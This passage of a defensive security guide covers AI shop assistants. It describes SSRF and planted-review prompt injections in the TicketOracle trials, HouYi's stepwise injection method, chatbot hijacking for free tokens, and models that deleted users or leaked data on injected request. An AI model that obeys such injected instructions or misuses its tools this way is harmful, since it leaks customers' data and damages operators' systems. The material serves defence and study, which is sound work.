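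1. A customer asks the assistant to check a page and gives the address of the shop's internal stock system.
2. The model returns a tool call containing that address.
3. The host application requests the page from its own server.
4. The stock system answers, because it accepts any request from inside the shop's network.
5. The model tells the customer what the page contains.

In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker gets a server to send requests to places the attacker can't reach directly. MITRE's *CWE-918*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes a server that fetches an address it has received without making sure the request goes to the expected destination. It lists the weakness as often prevalent in AI software.

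A server may be able to reach programs and data that outside computers can't. The loopback address, 127.0.0.1, always refers to the machine itself, so the host application can reach a program that listens only there, but other computers can't. On a rented cloud machine, a request to another internal address may return the machine's credentials. An address that begins with `file:` instead of `http:` may make the server read its own disk.

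*ToFu* (2026) describes a tool that takes screenshots of web pages for a model. The server checked only that the argument could be parsed as an address, so when given a `file:` address, the tool returned a picture of the file's or directory's contents. Tests that look for wrong data types or crashes found nothing, because the address was valid and every call finished normally.

MITRE lists such a flaw in LMDeploy, a toolkit for running language models. LMDeploy would fetch images from any address, and in April 2026 attackers used this to find open ports, the numbered points where a machine's programs accept connections.

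### TicketOracle

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built TicketOracle, described in August 2026, to test how readily models pass on such requests. The application has a database of concerts, ticket prices and reviews. When a visitor asks what a Metallica ticket costs, the assistant fetches the answer from the application's event pages. The assistant's only tool, `fetch_event_data`, requests any address the model supplies and returns the response, cut to a fixed length.

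An administration interface on the same server listens only on the loopback address. It shows users' personal details and can create or delete users and events. Its only protection is that outsiders can't connect to it directly, but they can reach it through the fetching tool.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested five scenarios:

- **Port probing.** The attacker asks the assistant to fetch an address with a particular port number, and learns from the reply whether a program is listening there.
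- **Data leak.** The assistant fetches the list of users and repeats their details.
- **Deletion.** The assistant fetches an address that deletes a user or an event, then reports the confirmation.
- **Blind deletion.** The effect is the same, but the response is empty, so the attacker gets no confirmation.
- **Planted review.** The attacker hides the request in a concert review, and the assistant reads it when another visitor asks about that concert.

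The first four are direct injections and the last is indirect. Each of seven models went through each scenario ten times in April 2026.

With an ordinary prompt, Llama 3.3 70B complied in all 40 direct trials, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 complied in none. DeepSeek R1 complied in 37 and Qwen3 Coder in 36. Each made only seven of the ten blind deletions, and Qwen3 Coder also missed one port probe. Gemini 3 Pro Preview carried out all ten ordinary deletions and leaked user data seven times, but never probed a port or made a blind deletion. GPT-oss 120B also carried out all ten ordinary deletions and probed ports three times, but had no successes in the other two scenarios.

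Ordinary deletion, which does lasting damage, succeeded most often, in 50 of 70 trials. It relied on a second fault in the application. TicketOracle's administration interface deletes a user when it receives a GET request, the kind a browser uses to open a page, although by convention a GET request changes nothing. The tool can send only GET requests, so both deletion scenarios would have failed with every model if the interface had accepted deletions only through another kind of request.

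The scoring may also undercount harm. In blind deletion, a log recorded the request. In the other tests, a trial counted as a success only if the assistant both fetched the address and repeated the result to the attacker, so a model that deleted a user without reporting the result would have counted as resisting.

### Limits of the trials

The ten trials of each scenario shared one conversation, so the model could see its earlier answers. Claude Opus 4.6 at first explained at length why it refused to probe ports, but by the last trials it was refusing in almost a single word. A model that has complied once may likewise keep complying. A result of ten out of ten or zero out of ten is therefore weaker evidence than it would be from separate conversations. Even with separate conversations, an attack that works 26% of the time would fail in all ten trials about 5% of the time. Other testers have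 succeeded with injections against Claude Opus 4.6 when it was operating a graphical interface.

The attacker also supplied the complete address each time, so the model only had to copy it. The results don't show whether a model would work out an internal address from a vague request. This matters little for a fetching tool, since many internal addresses follow conventions that an attacker can guess.

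The wide spread between models does fit other evidence. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports a test of 27 models with injections that presented a forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. Twelve cheaper models attempted the action 60% of the time on average, compared with 19% for fifteen flagship models. A shop that answers thousands of routine questions a day has a reason to pick a cheaper model.

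### A stricter prompt

In a second version of TicketOracle, the prompt listed the permitted address patterns and events and told the model to refuse everything else. This prompt stopped all the direct attacks on every model.

The stricter prompt did not work as well against the planted review. With the ordinary prompt, the attack had succeeded six times out of ten on Llama 3.3, five times on GPT-oss and never on the other models. With the stricter prompt, it never succeeded on GPT-oss but succeeded all ten times on Llama. The review contained a claim that the list of permitted addresses now included the list of users, and Llama treated this as true.

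Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude that the stricter prompt amplified the attack on Llama. It is hard to tell whether it did, because they also added text about the allow-list to the review when they tested that prompt. The ten successes are still a problem for anyone relying on a prompt, since the address was not on the list.

They also write that the allow-list catches unlisted addresses before the model's reasoning can act on them. But the list was an instruction in the prompt that only the model applied, and the tool would still fetch any address it received. A few lines of code in the tool to check each address against the same list would have stopped the planted review on Llama as well.

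### Orders that anyone could look up

A tool can leak records even if its argument is much narrower than a web address. Sumit Shah reported a shop chatbot whose order lookup never checked who was asking. According to Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, every order number consisted of the same letters followed by six digits, so there were at most a million to try. The chatbot didn't limit how many requests a visitor could make, and it would give out the shipping details of several orders at once. Checking the format of the number would not have stopped the attacker, who was using real order numbers.

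*AuthProbe* (2026) gives a precise definition of a missing ownership check, which it calls broken object-level authorisation. The flaw exists if there is a user *a* and a record *o* such that

- *a* is not entitled to *o*, and
- a lookup with *a*'s credentials and *o*'s identifier returns *o*.

*AuthProbe* assumes that a user may read any record the application lists when that user asks for all their records. The shop could test its assistant the same way, by listing customer 5's orders and then asking for one of them while logged in as customer 6. The tester has to read the response, because some applications report success but return only a generic message.

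OWASP's 2025 list of the main risks to web applications puts both missing ownership checks and SSRF under broken access control (NVISO, *OWASP Top 10 2025*, 2026). In both cases, a server carries out a request without checking whether the person behind it is entitled to the result.

The security company Tenable found the same flaw as in Shah's case in a Yuma AI chatbot that several online shops use. Without logging in, any visitor could enter an email address or order number and get a customer's purchases and shipping address. Tenable rates the flaw as high severity and lists no known solution.

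### Is an ordinary request a prompt injection?

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian call the message to Shah's chatbot a prompt injection. The message asked for the contact information on an order, specifically the "digital address", meaning the email address. The label would fit if the developer had told the model not to give out email addresses, because the odd wording might have been a way around that rule. But if the model's task was simply to answer questions about orders, it did that task by answering.

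Black Lantern Security's *Artificial Foolishness* describes a similar case, in which every attempt to use prompt injection to push a client's public chatbot beyond its set boundaries failed. The chatbot then offered to fetch the first hundred rows of a table. The tester accepted and received a hundred customers' sensitive data. Black Lantern Security says this was not a traditional prompt injection. The client took the chatbot down the same day.

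The flaw can also occur without a model. GitHub Security Lab found that the shop software Spree would show a guest's completed order to anyone who had the order number, without requiring the order's secret token.

It seems better to call these cases missing ownership checks and keep "prompt injection" for attacks like those on TicketOracle, where the attacker presented messages as having authority they lacked. The name matters because a developer who thinks the problem is prompt injection may add a filter for suspicious messages, which wouldn't catch a polite question about an order.

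### Which tools and which values

Software for building assistants usually lets developers choose which tools a model can call. Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and a toolkit from the payment company Stripe. All limit which tools a model can call, but by default none checks whether the values in a particular call are authorised. They may check that an account number is text, as required, but not whether a shop should pay money into that account.

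OpenAI's *Function calling* documentation suggests a tool that looks up account details for a given user ID. The host application should take that ID from the login instead of making it a tool argument, so that a customer can't get the model to supply someone else's ID.

Mellafe Zuvic also built a checker, ScopeGate, that runs between the model and the tools. It refuses a call if the tool isn't on its list, if a restricted value isn't on that argument's allow-list, or if a payment is above a ceiling. Some tools need a key that prevents the same action from running twice. If the checker hits an error, it refuses the call. The shop's staff, not a model, must write the rules, because an injection that can change a tool call could also change a model-written rule.

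In a demonstration with a mock payment system, LangChain's normal code accepted an attacker's account for payouts, but ScopeGate refused the same call. ScopeGate also refused all 48 altered calls in a fixed test. An earlier version of ScopeGate had let through an amount of "not a number", a value that is never greater than any ceiling. Another model then made 40 attempts to get past ScopeGate and received the reason for each refusal. ScopeGate blocked all 29 attempts that were well-formed unauthorised calls.

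The tool's own designer ran these tests, and they are small, but the method is sound and doesn't depend on the model. A fixed list suits payout accounts, which rarely change. For orders, the list of permitted values differs for every customer and grows with every purchase, so the check belongs in the database lookup.

### Letting the program build the address

TicketOracle's assistant never needed to supply a web address, because it only answers questions about concerts. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend that the model identify an event and the application decide which address to contact. With a numbered list of events, a question about reviews might go like this:

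1. The model returns a tool call for reviews with the event number 417.
2. The program checks that 417 is a whole number and belongs to a listed event. If not, it refuses.
3. The program puts the number into an address that the developer wrote, giving `https://tickets.example/events/417/reviews`.
4. The server checks that this user may read what the address leads to.
5. The network allows the connection because the event server is an approved destination.

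An attacker who controls the model's output can now get reviews of the wrong concert. The second step matters because an attacker could still change the rest of the address if the program pasted in whatever text it received.

Reviews are public, so the fourth step has little to do here. For an order, the server can run a query that the developer wrote:

`SELECT status, street FROM orders WHERE order_id = ? AND customer_id = ?`

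The model supplies only the order number, and the customer's number comes from the login system, as with the row rule for generated SQL. A request for a stranger's order therefore returns nothing. A visitor without an account needs another form of proof, such as a secret token the shop emailed with the receipt. An order number or an email address isn't enough, because other people may know or guess it.

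A developer who hands this work to an AI coding agent should check the result. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol filled in missing code in LocalAI, an application for running models. The agent studied the surrounding code and tested its work carefully, but the finished program would fetch any address and read any file on the server's disk. According to the benchmark, agents avoid this family of flaws less often than any other. An agent can't tell from a function that fetches files which files outsiders may have, because that depends on where and how the program runs.

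### Blocking internal destinations

Network rules limit the damage if the program's own checks fail. The safest rules block every outgoing connection from the assistant's server except those to a short list of destinations, such as the event server and the model provider.

A firewall between machines would not have protected TicketOracle, because a request to the loopback address never leaves the machine. The developer could instead block such requests with a rule on the server itself, or run the fetching tool on a separate machine where the loopback address exposes nothing valuable. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also recommend that administration interfaces require a login, even for requests from inside the network. A login would have stopped the fetching tool from reading or deleting users, because the tool has no password to send.

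Some assistants have to fetch pages that no developer could list in advance, such as an article a user wants summarised. The program can't build those addresses itself, so it has to block internal destinations instead. MITRE rates such blocklists as only moderately effective, though they may be the strongest option available. In past flaws from its catalogue, blocking failed because one program misread internal addresses written in octal or hexadecimal, and another checked the first address but then followed a redirect to a local one.

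A domain name that looks public can also resolve to a private address, so the program has to check the IP address it is about to connect to, and check again after every redirect.

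## Output published in the host's name and free use of the host's model

The shop's assistant can cause harm even if its database, chat page and network rules have no flaws. If a customer gets it to write a rude poem about the shop, the harm comes from people who take the poem for the shop's own words. If a customer gets it to write a school essay, the text harms nobody, but the shop pays to generate it.

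Escaping the output does not help in either case, because a sentence such as "We are the worst shop in Britain" contains no characters that need escaping. The output goes to a human reader, and no encoding can indicate who chose the words.

### Posts under a company's name

The Twitter bot that threatened the president in September 2022 belonged to Remoteli.io, a site that lists remote jobs. According to Gizmodo's *Users Exploit a Twitter Remote Work Bot to Claim Responsibility*, other users got it to claim responsibility for the Challenger space shuttle disaster. The Decoder reported that some of its public posts contained false news or broke Twitter's rules. Ars Technica's *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered “prompt injection” hack* (2022) reports that hundreds of people tried the trick once word spread, and the bot then shut down.

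One user also got the bot to post its instructions, which were apparently to be positive about remote work and to write as "we". The threat was also about remote work, and it began with "we", which made things worse because readers would naturally take it as a statement by the company.

### Private chats that became public

Only the user sees a chat assistant's reply until they share a screenshot of it. In 2023, users shared several screenshots from Chevrolet of Watsonville, a car dealer whose website had a chatbot "Powered by ChatGPT". The Autopian's *Chevy Dealer’s AI Chatbot Allegedly Sold A New Tahoe For $1* describes screenshots in which the chatbot wrote Python code for the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow, recommended a Ford pickup truck to one user, and agreed to sell another a new Chevrolet Tahoe for $1. The screenshots spread across several social networks, and the dealer removed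 the chatbot.

The parcel company DPD had a similar experience in January 2024. Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in London, asked its chatbot about a missing parcel, but it couldn't help or give him a phone number for customer services. He then got it to tell a joke, write a poem about a useless chatbot, and swear. It also called DPD "the worst delivery firm in the world". His post about the exchange had 1.1 million views within days (BusinessLIVE, *There once was a chatbot named DPD that could joke and swear*, 2024). DPD blamed an error after a system update and switched off the AI part of its chat. The chatbot seemed to be back online four days after the post (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless,’ writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings*, 2024).

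Screenshots are weaker evidence than posts from a company's own account because anyone can edit the text of a web page in their browser before taking a picture of it. The blog post *The McDonald's AI Story Was Fake* describes a popular story about a McDonald's chatbot that wrote Python code as a fabrication. The Autopian could not test the Watsonville chatbot because the dealer had already removed it. A company that keeps its chat logs can find out whether its assistant produced the words in a screenshot.

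### When a company has to pay for a chatbot's mistake

A wrong reply can cost a company money even without an attack. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket, but it linked to a page on which the airline ruled out reductions after the trip. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the dispute to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia.

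In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers (2024) called this "a remarkable submission" and found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Rivers awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) still treats the decision as the point when companies' legal exposure became clear.

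Moffatt won on the ground of negligent misrepresentation, which requires all of the following:

- The company owed the customer a duty of care.
- Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
- It made the statement negligently.
- The customer reasonably relied on it.
- The customer lost something as a result.

The user who obtained the $1 Tahoe offer would probably fail the fourth test, because it is hard to rely reasonably on a promise after tricking a chatbot into making it. A customer would have a better case if an indirect injection in someone else's product review made the shop's assistant invent a refund policy. The customer would not know about the injection, and the dispute would be about whether the shop had taken reasonable care.

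This is a lot to infer from one small-claims decision, which other courts don't have to follow. Air Canada also gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so the case may not have involved a language model.

### HouYi and the borrowed model

Someone can use a host's model for free without publishing the output. The Chevrolet chatbot's fluid-flow code embarrassed the dealer, but it was also real programming work that the dealer or its supplier paid for.

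Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications*, studied how widely this was possible. They first tried known injection techniques on ten commercial applications and had partial success with only two. Many applications treated the user's text as material to analyse. One, which listed the pros and cons of a decision, analysed the injected instruction instead of following it. Others displayed output only if it was in a certain format, or timed out if the model responded too slowly.

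Liu and colleagues then built HouYi, a tool that attacks an application from outside, without access to its prompt or code:

1. HouYi sends the application ordinary questions, and a language model infers from the answers what the application does and what format it expects.
2. HouYi writes a normal-looking request to keep the application working as usual.
3. It adds text intended to make the model treat that request as finished.
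4. It adds the attacker's own request, worded to fit the format and length that the application will display.
5. A language model judges the reply. If the attack failed, HouYi rewrites the text from steps 2 and 3 and tries again.

Liu and colleagues took the idea for the third step from SQL injection, where an apostrophe that closes a quoted string early serves the same purpose.

The prompt injection attack HouYi achieved at least one of five goals on 31 of the 36 applications tested. The goals included writing code, writing a spam email and revealing the developer's prompt. Ten vendors confirmed the findings, including the maker of Notion, a note-taking program with over 20 million users. Of the five applications that resisted, three used models specialised for a single task, and another processed the model's output in several stages before displaying anything. Common defences that rearrange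 the prompt, such as putting the developer's instructions both before and after the user's text, did not stop HouYi.

The models are now old, and the count of 31 vulnerable applications may have been too high even then. Some of the applications were general chatbots, and writing code on request is hardly outside a general chatbot's task. Liu and colleagues made this point about two chatbots in their first round of tests but later counted both as vulnerable.

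Their cost estimate concerns Parea, a free application that improved the wording of users' prompts:

`90,000 tokens a minute × 1,440 minutes × $0.002 per 1,000 tokens = $259.20 a day`

This calculation uses 2023 prices and assumes that attackers use 90,000 tokens every minute, day and night. Liu and colleagues also mention possible losses in the millions of dollars. Exploiting all 31 applications at Parea's rate for a year would cost about $2.9 million, so losses that large are possible but would require very persistent attackers.

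### Chipotle's ordering assistant

Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* reports that in March 2026 developers found that Pepper, an assistant that takes orders for the restaurant chain Chipotle, would also answer programming questions. One of them, Maksim Soltan, worked out how the chat window communicated with Chipotle's server, which let other programs send requests to the server. Rob Dezendorf then connected Pepper to OpenCode, an open-source coding tool, and called the result ChipotlAI Max.

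Chipotle soon changed Pepper to block this. By then Dezendorf had published instructions for doing the same with other companies' assistants, including those of Home Depot, Sephora and Expedia.

The connection to OpenCode matters more than the first discovery, because a person typing into a chat box can't use many tokens, while a coding tool can send large files repeatedly. Suppose the shop pays £2 per million tokens. An ordinary conversation of 5,000 tokens costs it a penny. A coding request of 100,000 tokens costs 20p, and 500 of those in a day cost £100.

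Opinions differ on how much companies should worry. Yafit Lev-Aritz, a law professor whom Gizmodo interviewed, thought the activity did not meaningfully affect Chipotle's costs. Singh (2026), in *AI companies must watch out for freeloaders burning tokens for free*, warns that such use can wreck profit margins. Singh is an executive at Stripe, which sells fraud-prevention tools and so has an interest in the warning. The two are also discussing different businesses, since tokens are a large expense for a startup whose whole product is a model's output but a small one for a restaurant chain.

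### Embarrassments or vulnerabilities?

Willison thinks tricking a tool is no crisis when only the user sees the output, though he accepts that a screenshot could embarrass the company. He told Ars Technica that harm beyond this was unlikely. DPD's experience supports him, since Beauchamp gained no access to anything and could have written the poem himself.

Remoteli.io's case is harder to dismiss. Security engineers use "integrity" to mean that only authorised people can change information, and this applies to a company's public statements. If a stranger had guessed the bot's password and posted the same threat, most people would have called it a security breach. That would have been worse than what happened, because the stranger could also have deleted posts or locked the company out. But readers would have seen the same words under the same name, and the company would have had just as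 little control over them.

It therefore seems reasonable to treat attacker-chosen content as a vulnerability when the host application publishes it or shows it to other customers, and as an embarrassment when users have to publish it themselves. Whether free use is a security problem depends more on the amount. Joseph DeMarco, a lawyer who spoke to Gizmodo, compared ChipotlAI Max to taking too many free cheese samples at a supermarket. That comparison is fair for a few questions, but an automated tool that uses up the assistant's budget is a security problem because paying customers can no longer get an answer.

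### Limiting the damage

The available measures work on different parts of the problem:

| Measure | Effect on words in the company's name | Effect on free use |
|---|---|---|
| Topic filter | Misses false statements about the company's own business | Stops many off-topic requests |
| Prewritten replies | Stop the model from inventing statements | Leave little worth taking |
| Label on the output | Warns some readers | None |
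| Approval by staff | Stops most bad replies, but slowly | Comes after the company has paid for the tokens |
| Spending limit | None | Caps the loss |

A day or so after the Chevrolet story spread, The Autopian tried chatbots at other dealers that appeared to use the same supplier's software. They refused off-topic questions, even when the questions were loosely tied to cars. This was only a quick test by journalists, and an attack like HouYi's, which opens with a normal-looking request, would be a harder test. A filter should therefore check the reply as well as the question. Even a perfect topic filter would have allowed the $1 Tahoe deal, because selling cars was the chatbot's subject.

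Willison argues that a filter that is 95% effective is inadequate for security, because attackers will find the other 5% and probably share it. He is right about public statements, since one bad post can be enough to harm the shop. An imperfect filter is more acceptable for limiting free use of the model, because stopping 95% of that use saves roughly 95% of the money it would cost, at least until people learn what gets through.

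Replies chosen from a fixed set would have prevented DPD's poem, though staff can also write a wrong reply in advance.

Labels have done little to protect the hosts in these cases. Remoteli.io's profile described its account as "an OpenAI driven bot". The Chevrolet chatbot's window named ChatGPT, and users may have learned from this what they could get from the chatbot. Air Canada's chatbot linked to the correct policy, but the airline still lost its case. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. A prominent warning beside each reply might protect a company better than a link, but Rivers's reasoning makes it risky to rely on a warning.

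Human approval works only if the right person gives it. Willison suggests that an assistant show users an email before sending it, which helps protect them from an indirect injection. This step doesn't help when the user is the attacker, who will approve the output. Remoteli.io's posts would have needed approval from an employee, and a reply about remote work could have waited an hour for it. Customers in a chat won't wait that long, so the shop might require approval only for replies that promise a refund or a discount.

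Spending limits work even when the shop doesn't recognise an attack. An allowance of 20,000 tokens a day per account is enough for four ordinary conversations, and it limits what a coding tool can cost the shop to 4p a day per account. The shop also has to limit how many accounts one person can open, or require a login if the chat is open to everyone. Limiting replies to a short length makes the assistant less useful for programming, although Liu and colleagues point out that an attacker can collect a long answer in pieces.

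A daily limit for the whole shop protects against whatever the account limits miss, but an attacker who uses up that allowance also shuts the assistant down for everyone else until the next day.

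## Limiting output to fixed choices and formats

A customer who writes to a shop's AI assistant usually wants one of a few things, such as a delivery date or a refund. The model could return only a label, such as `delivery` or `refund`, and ordinary code could handle the request. An attacker who took control of the model's output could then choose a label, but couldn't write a database query, a script or an offensive message.

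Developers can limit output at three levels:

| Limit | Example of a reply | What an attacker can still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Choice from a fixed list | `refund` | Which listed value comes back |
| Typed record | `{"action": "refund", "order": 1182, "damaged": true}` | Each value, within its type and range |
| Format with free text | `{"order": 1182, "message": "Your parcel is late."}` | The message, word for word |

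The last two replies are in JSON, a notation that writes a record as named fields inside curly brackets. A typed record contains only numbers, true or false, and values from fixed lists. Developers call output in a set format like this "structured output", and programs can read it reliably. A record with even one free-text field belongs in the bottom row, however strict the limits on its other fields.

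### Checking a finished reply

The simplest way to limit output is to let the model write anything and then check the reply. The host application compares the reply with an allow-list, or parses it and checks each field against a schema, which describes the fields and their permitted types. If anything doesn't match, the application discards the reply and either asks the model again or shows the customer a prepared message.

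This check takes a few lines of code and works with any model, but it has to cover the whole reply. If the code only searches for the word "refund", the reply "I can't offer a refund" will start a refund. The host application also must not repeat the discarded text in an error message, because that would still send it to the browser.

Discarded replies cost time and tokens. An attacker can cause a lot of them, but no unlisted value gets past the check.

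### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding stops the model from producing an invalid reply in the first place. The software that runs the model intervenes before each token:

1. It keeps track of the reply's position in a grammar, the set of rules that defines valid replies.
2. It finds every token that could come next at that position.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero.
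4. It renormalises the remaining probabilities, dividing each by their total so that they add up to 1.
5. It chooses a token in the usual way, adds it to the reply and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

Xu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets*, give the rule as a formula. If p(i) is the model's probability for token i, and A is the set of permitted tokens, the new probability is

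`q(i) = p(i) / Z for tokens in A, and 0 for all others`

where Z is the sum of p(j) over every token j in A. In practice, the software sets the scores of forbidden tokens to minus infinity before it applies the softmax function. A prompt can't do this, since it only ever leads to finite scores.

Suppose each of the shop's labels is a single token, and a customer's message has made the model very likely to start writing the attacker's text instead:

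| Next token | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the attacker's text | 90% | 0% |
| `refund` | 2% | 20% |
| `delivery` | 5% | 50% |
| `other` | 3% | 30% |

The three labels have a combined probability of 10%, so dividing by 0.10 makes each ten times as likely. The model can't output the attacker's text, however many times the attacker tries. But the message can still influence which label the model chooses. If the attacker rewords it so that `refund` has 8% before masking and the other two labels have 1% each, `refund` will have 80% afterwards.

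The label `other` lets the model classify messages that fit neither `refund` nor `delivery`. Without it, the model would have to give a question about opening hours one of those two labels, because masking always produces a permitted answer, even if none fits.

Many labels are longer than one token. Xu and Bouyarmane use the list `medical_billing`, `medical_coding` and `medical_records` as an example. With their small example vocabulary, the first token must be `medical` and the next must be `_bill`, `_cod` or `_rec`.

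Masking one token at a time can distort the choice between labels that span several tokens. Suppose the list contains `delivery_late` and `refund`, and the model gives `delivery` a 60% probability as the first token and `refund` 40%. After `delivery`, it gives `_late` only 1% and nearly all the rest to `_fee`, which would make an unlisted label. Without masking, the model would output `delivery_late` 0.6% of the time and `refund` 40%. With masking, `_late` is the only allowed continuation, so the model outputs `delivery_late` 60% of the time. Single-token labels avoid this problem.

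JSON records can contain other records, so the software also has to keep track of which brackets are still open. *XGrammar-2* (2026) describes how XGrammar, a common engine for constrained decoding, does this with a pushdown automaton, a simple machine that keeps a stack of unfinished parts. To save time, XGrammar works out in advance which tokens are always valid or always invalid at each position, so it has only a few left to check while the model is writing.

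### Why the finished reply still needs a check

*Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) points out that constrained decoding guarantees the form of a completed reply, but not that the reply will finish or have the right meaning. If the model reaches its length limit halfway through a field, the host application receives an incomplete record.

The constraint may also fail. *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?* (2026) reports on eight models run locally. The software serving one of them, gpt-oss-20b, silently dropped the constraints. With another model, constrained decoding wrongly rejected well-formed text in about one request in five.

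Schema enforcement by the model's provider can also fail. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) compared three models with and without it on 115 audio-based tasks. With enforcement, the share of replies that passed the JSON test rose from 86.0% to 95.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash but fell from 86.9% to 80.8% for GPT-5.4.

A shop that relies on a format for its security should therefore have its own code check every finished reply. Constrained decoding reduces the number of replies that fail the check.

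### Speed and format compliance

Constrained decoding used to slow models considerably because the software had to check the whole vocabulary before each token. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that requiring JSON slowed two 8-billion-parameter models by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27 on a current serving program. The expected slowdown had been a factor of two or more.

The choice of engine affects speed. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five small models on 14 tasks each. XGrammar took 4 to 8 milliseconds to prepare a schema and usually reduced speed by less than 4%. Outlines, an older engine, took an average of 2.0 to 4.9 seconds per schema, depending on the model, and slowed four of the five models by 9% to 13%.

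Long lists of permitted values are harder to enforce. According to Xu and Bouyarmane, OpenAI's structured output accepts at most 1,000 listed values and Google's Gemini fails at about 120, though the documentation they cite for both limits dates from 2024. A shop with 10,000 products would exceed both. They use a trie, a tree in which values that begin the same way share a branch. The software works out the permitted tokens for each point in the tree beforehand, then looks them up during generation. With 256 requests running at once, the trie handled 219 requests a second and produced only values on the list, while XGrammar handled 7.5 requests a second.

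For more complicated formats, *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) describes a method that finds the permitted tokens up to 700 times faster than the best alternative for programming languages, and up to 30 times faster for JSON schemas. These speedups apply only to that step, not to generating a whole reply. Even so, slowness is now seldom a good reason to avoid constrained decoding.

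In Chavan's tests, both engines made every reply match its schema. Without them, the two weakest models failed on three tasks out of 14, and the best model on none. Larger schemas can still fail. *ExtractBench* (2026) found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each support only part of JSON Schema, the standard language for describing JSON records, and that none of the three returned valid output for a 369-field schema for company financial reports.

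### Effects on the quality of answers

*Inference for Reasoning Models* separates the effect of asking for JSON from the effect of enforcing it. Three models answered 200 school maths problems under each condition:

| Model | Correct, no format | Correct, JSON requested | Correct, JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

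Asking for a format made little difference, but enforcing it lowered Llama's score by 25 percentage points. Large models can lose accuracy too. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), constraining the output lowered the accuracy of the 405-billion-parameter model Hermes 4 from 92.5% to 35.0%, although constraints helped some weaker models.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that masking itself is not the cause. They prove that it can't make the right answer less likely if the prompt and the model's preceding reasoning stay the same and the format permits that answer. This follows from the formula above, because at each step masking divides the probability of a permitted token by Z, which is at most 1. In their experiments on eleven models, constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding whenever the prompt and expected format were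 the same. The largest gains, up to 17.4%, came from ruling out impossible answers as well as badly formatted ones. For example, when a task asked for the last letters of four words, the researchers permitted only four-letter answers.

This doesn't fully explain Llama's result, because the models were asked for JSON in both of the last two conditions. Enforcement may have changed Llama's reasoning by preventing it from writing out its working before the answer. The effect varies so much between models that a developer has to test the one the shop will use.

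Nguyen and colleagues also tested a compromise in which the model reasons freely and the software constrains only the final answer. This added fewer than 15 tokens. The reasoning is free text, so the host application should discard it and pass on only the answer.

The proof doesn't help with security, because the same division also makes wrong answers more likely if they are permitted. In the shop's example, it raised the probability of `refund` from 2% to 20%, whether or not the customer was entitled to a refund.

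Models also put wrong values into valid records when no attacker is involved. All 21 models in *The Structured Output Benchmark* passed its JSON test more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right. In Chavan's tests, constraints corrected prices that models had written as text instead of numbers, but couldn't make one model carry out the second of two required actions. Another model produced a second action, an email, but its body read only "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

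Tool calls can also be valid but wrong. On a standard test of tool use, *Inference for Reasoning Models* found that enforcing a schema raised the share of Qwen's calls that were valid from 84.5% to 100%, but the share that were correct rose only from 52.0% to 57.5%. Mistral-7B still called a tool in more than half of the cases where none was suitable.

### Willison's two models

The shop may want an assistant that reads reviews or emails from strangers and also has tools. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting this work between two models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never receives text from strangers. The quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. Ordinary code, which Willison calls the controller, passes material between them.

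Suppose a user asks for a summary of their latest email:

1. The privileged model tells the controller to fetch the email and store it as `$VAR1`.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`.
3. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as `$VAR2`.
4. The privileged model tells the controller to display `$VAR2`.
5. The controller shows the summary to the user.

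The privileged model receives only the names of the variables, so an injection in the email can spoil the summary or put a malicious link in it, but can't make the privileged model call a tool. Willison allows one exception to the rule that the quarantined model's output never reaches the privileged model. If the quarantined model sorts text into fixed categories, the controller can check that the output is one of them and pass it on.

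Willison calls the design "pretty bad". It makes an assistant more complicated and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that lets text through removes the protection.

The design also protects the choice of tools better than the values those tools receive. In an example Willison later discussed, a user wants to send a client a document, and the quarantined model must find the document's name and the client's email address in a file. An injection in the file can't add another tool call, but it can supply the attacker's address, and the privileged model will have the document sent there. Researchers at Google DeepMind addressed this in 2025 with CaMeL, which extends the design with security policies on how tools may use such values.

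### Numbers and choices in place of text

In Willison's design, the privileged model can't base a decision on what a stranger has written, apart from a category. A shopping assistant that never learns what reviewers think can't prefer a well-reviewed kettle. Type-directed privilege separation, the method that Jacob and colleagues propose, lets the quarantined model return information of four types:

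- whole numbers
- decimal numbers
- true or false
- a choice from a list that the developer has written and checked

Free text is not allowed into the privileged model's prompt because any sentence there could act as an instruction, whereas a score such as 7 can't.

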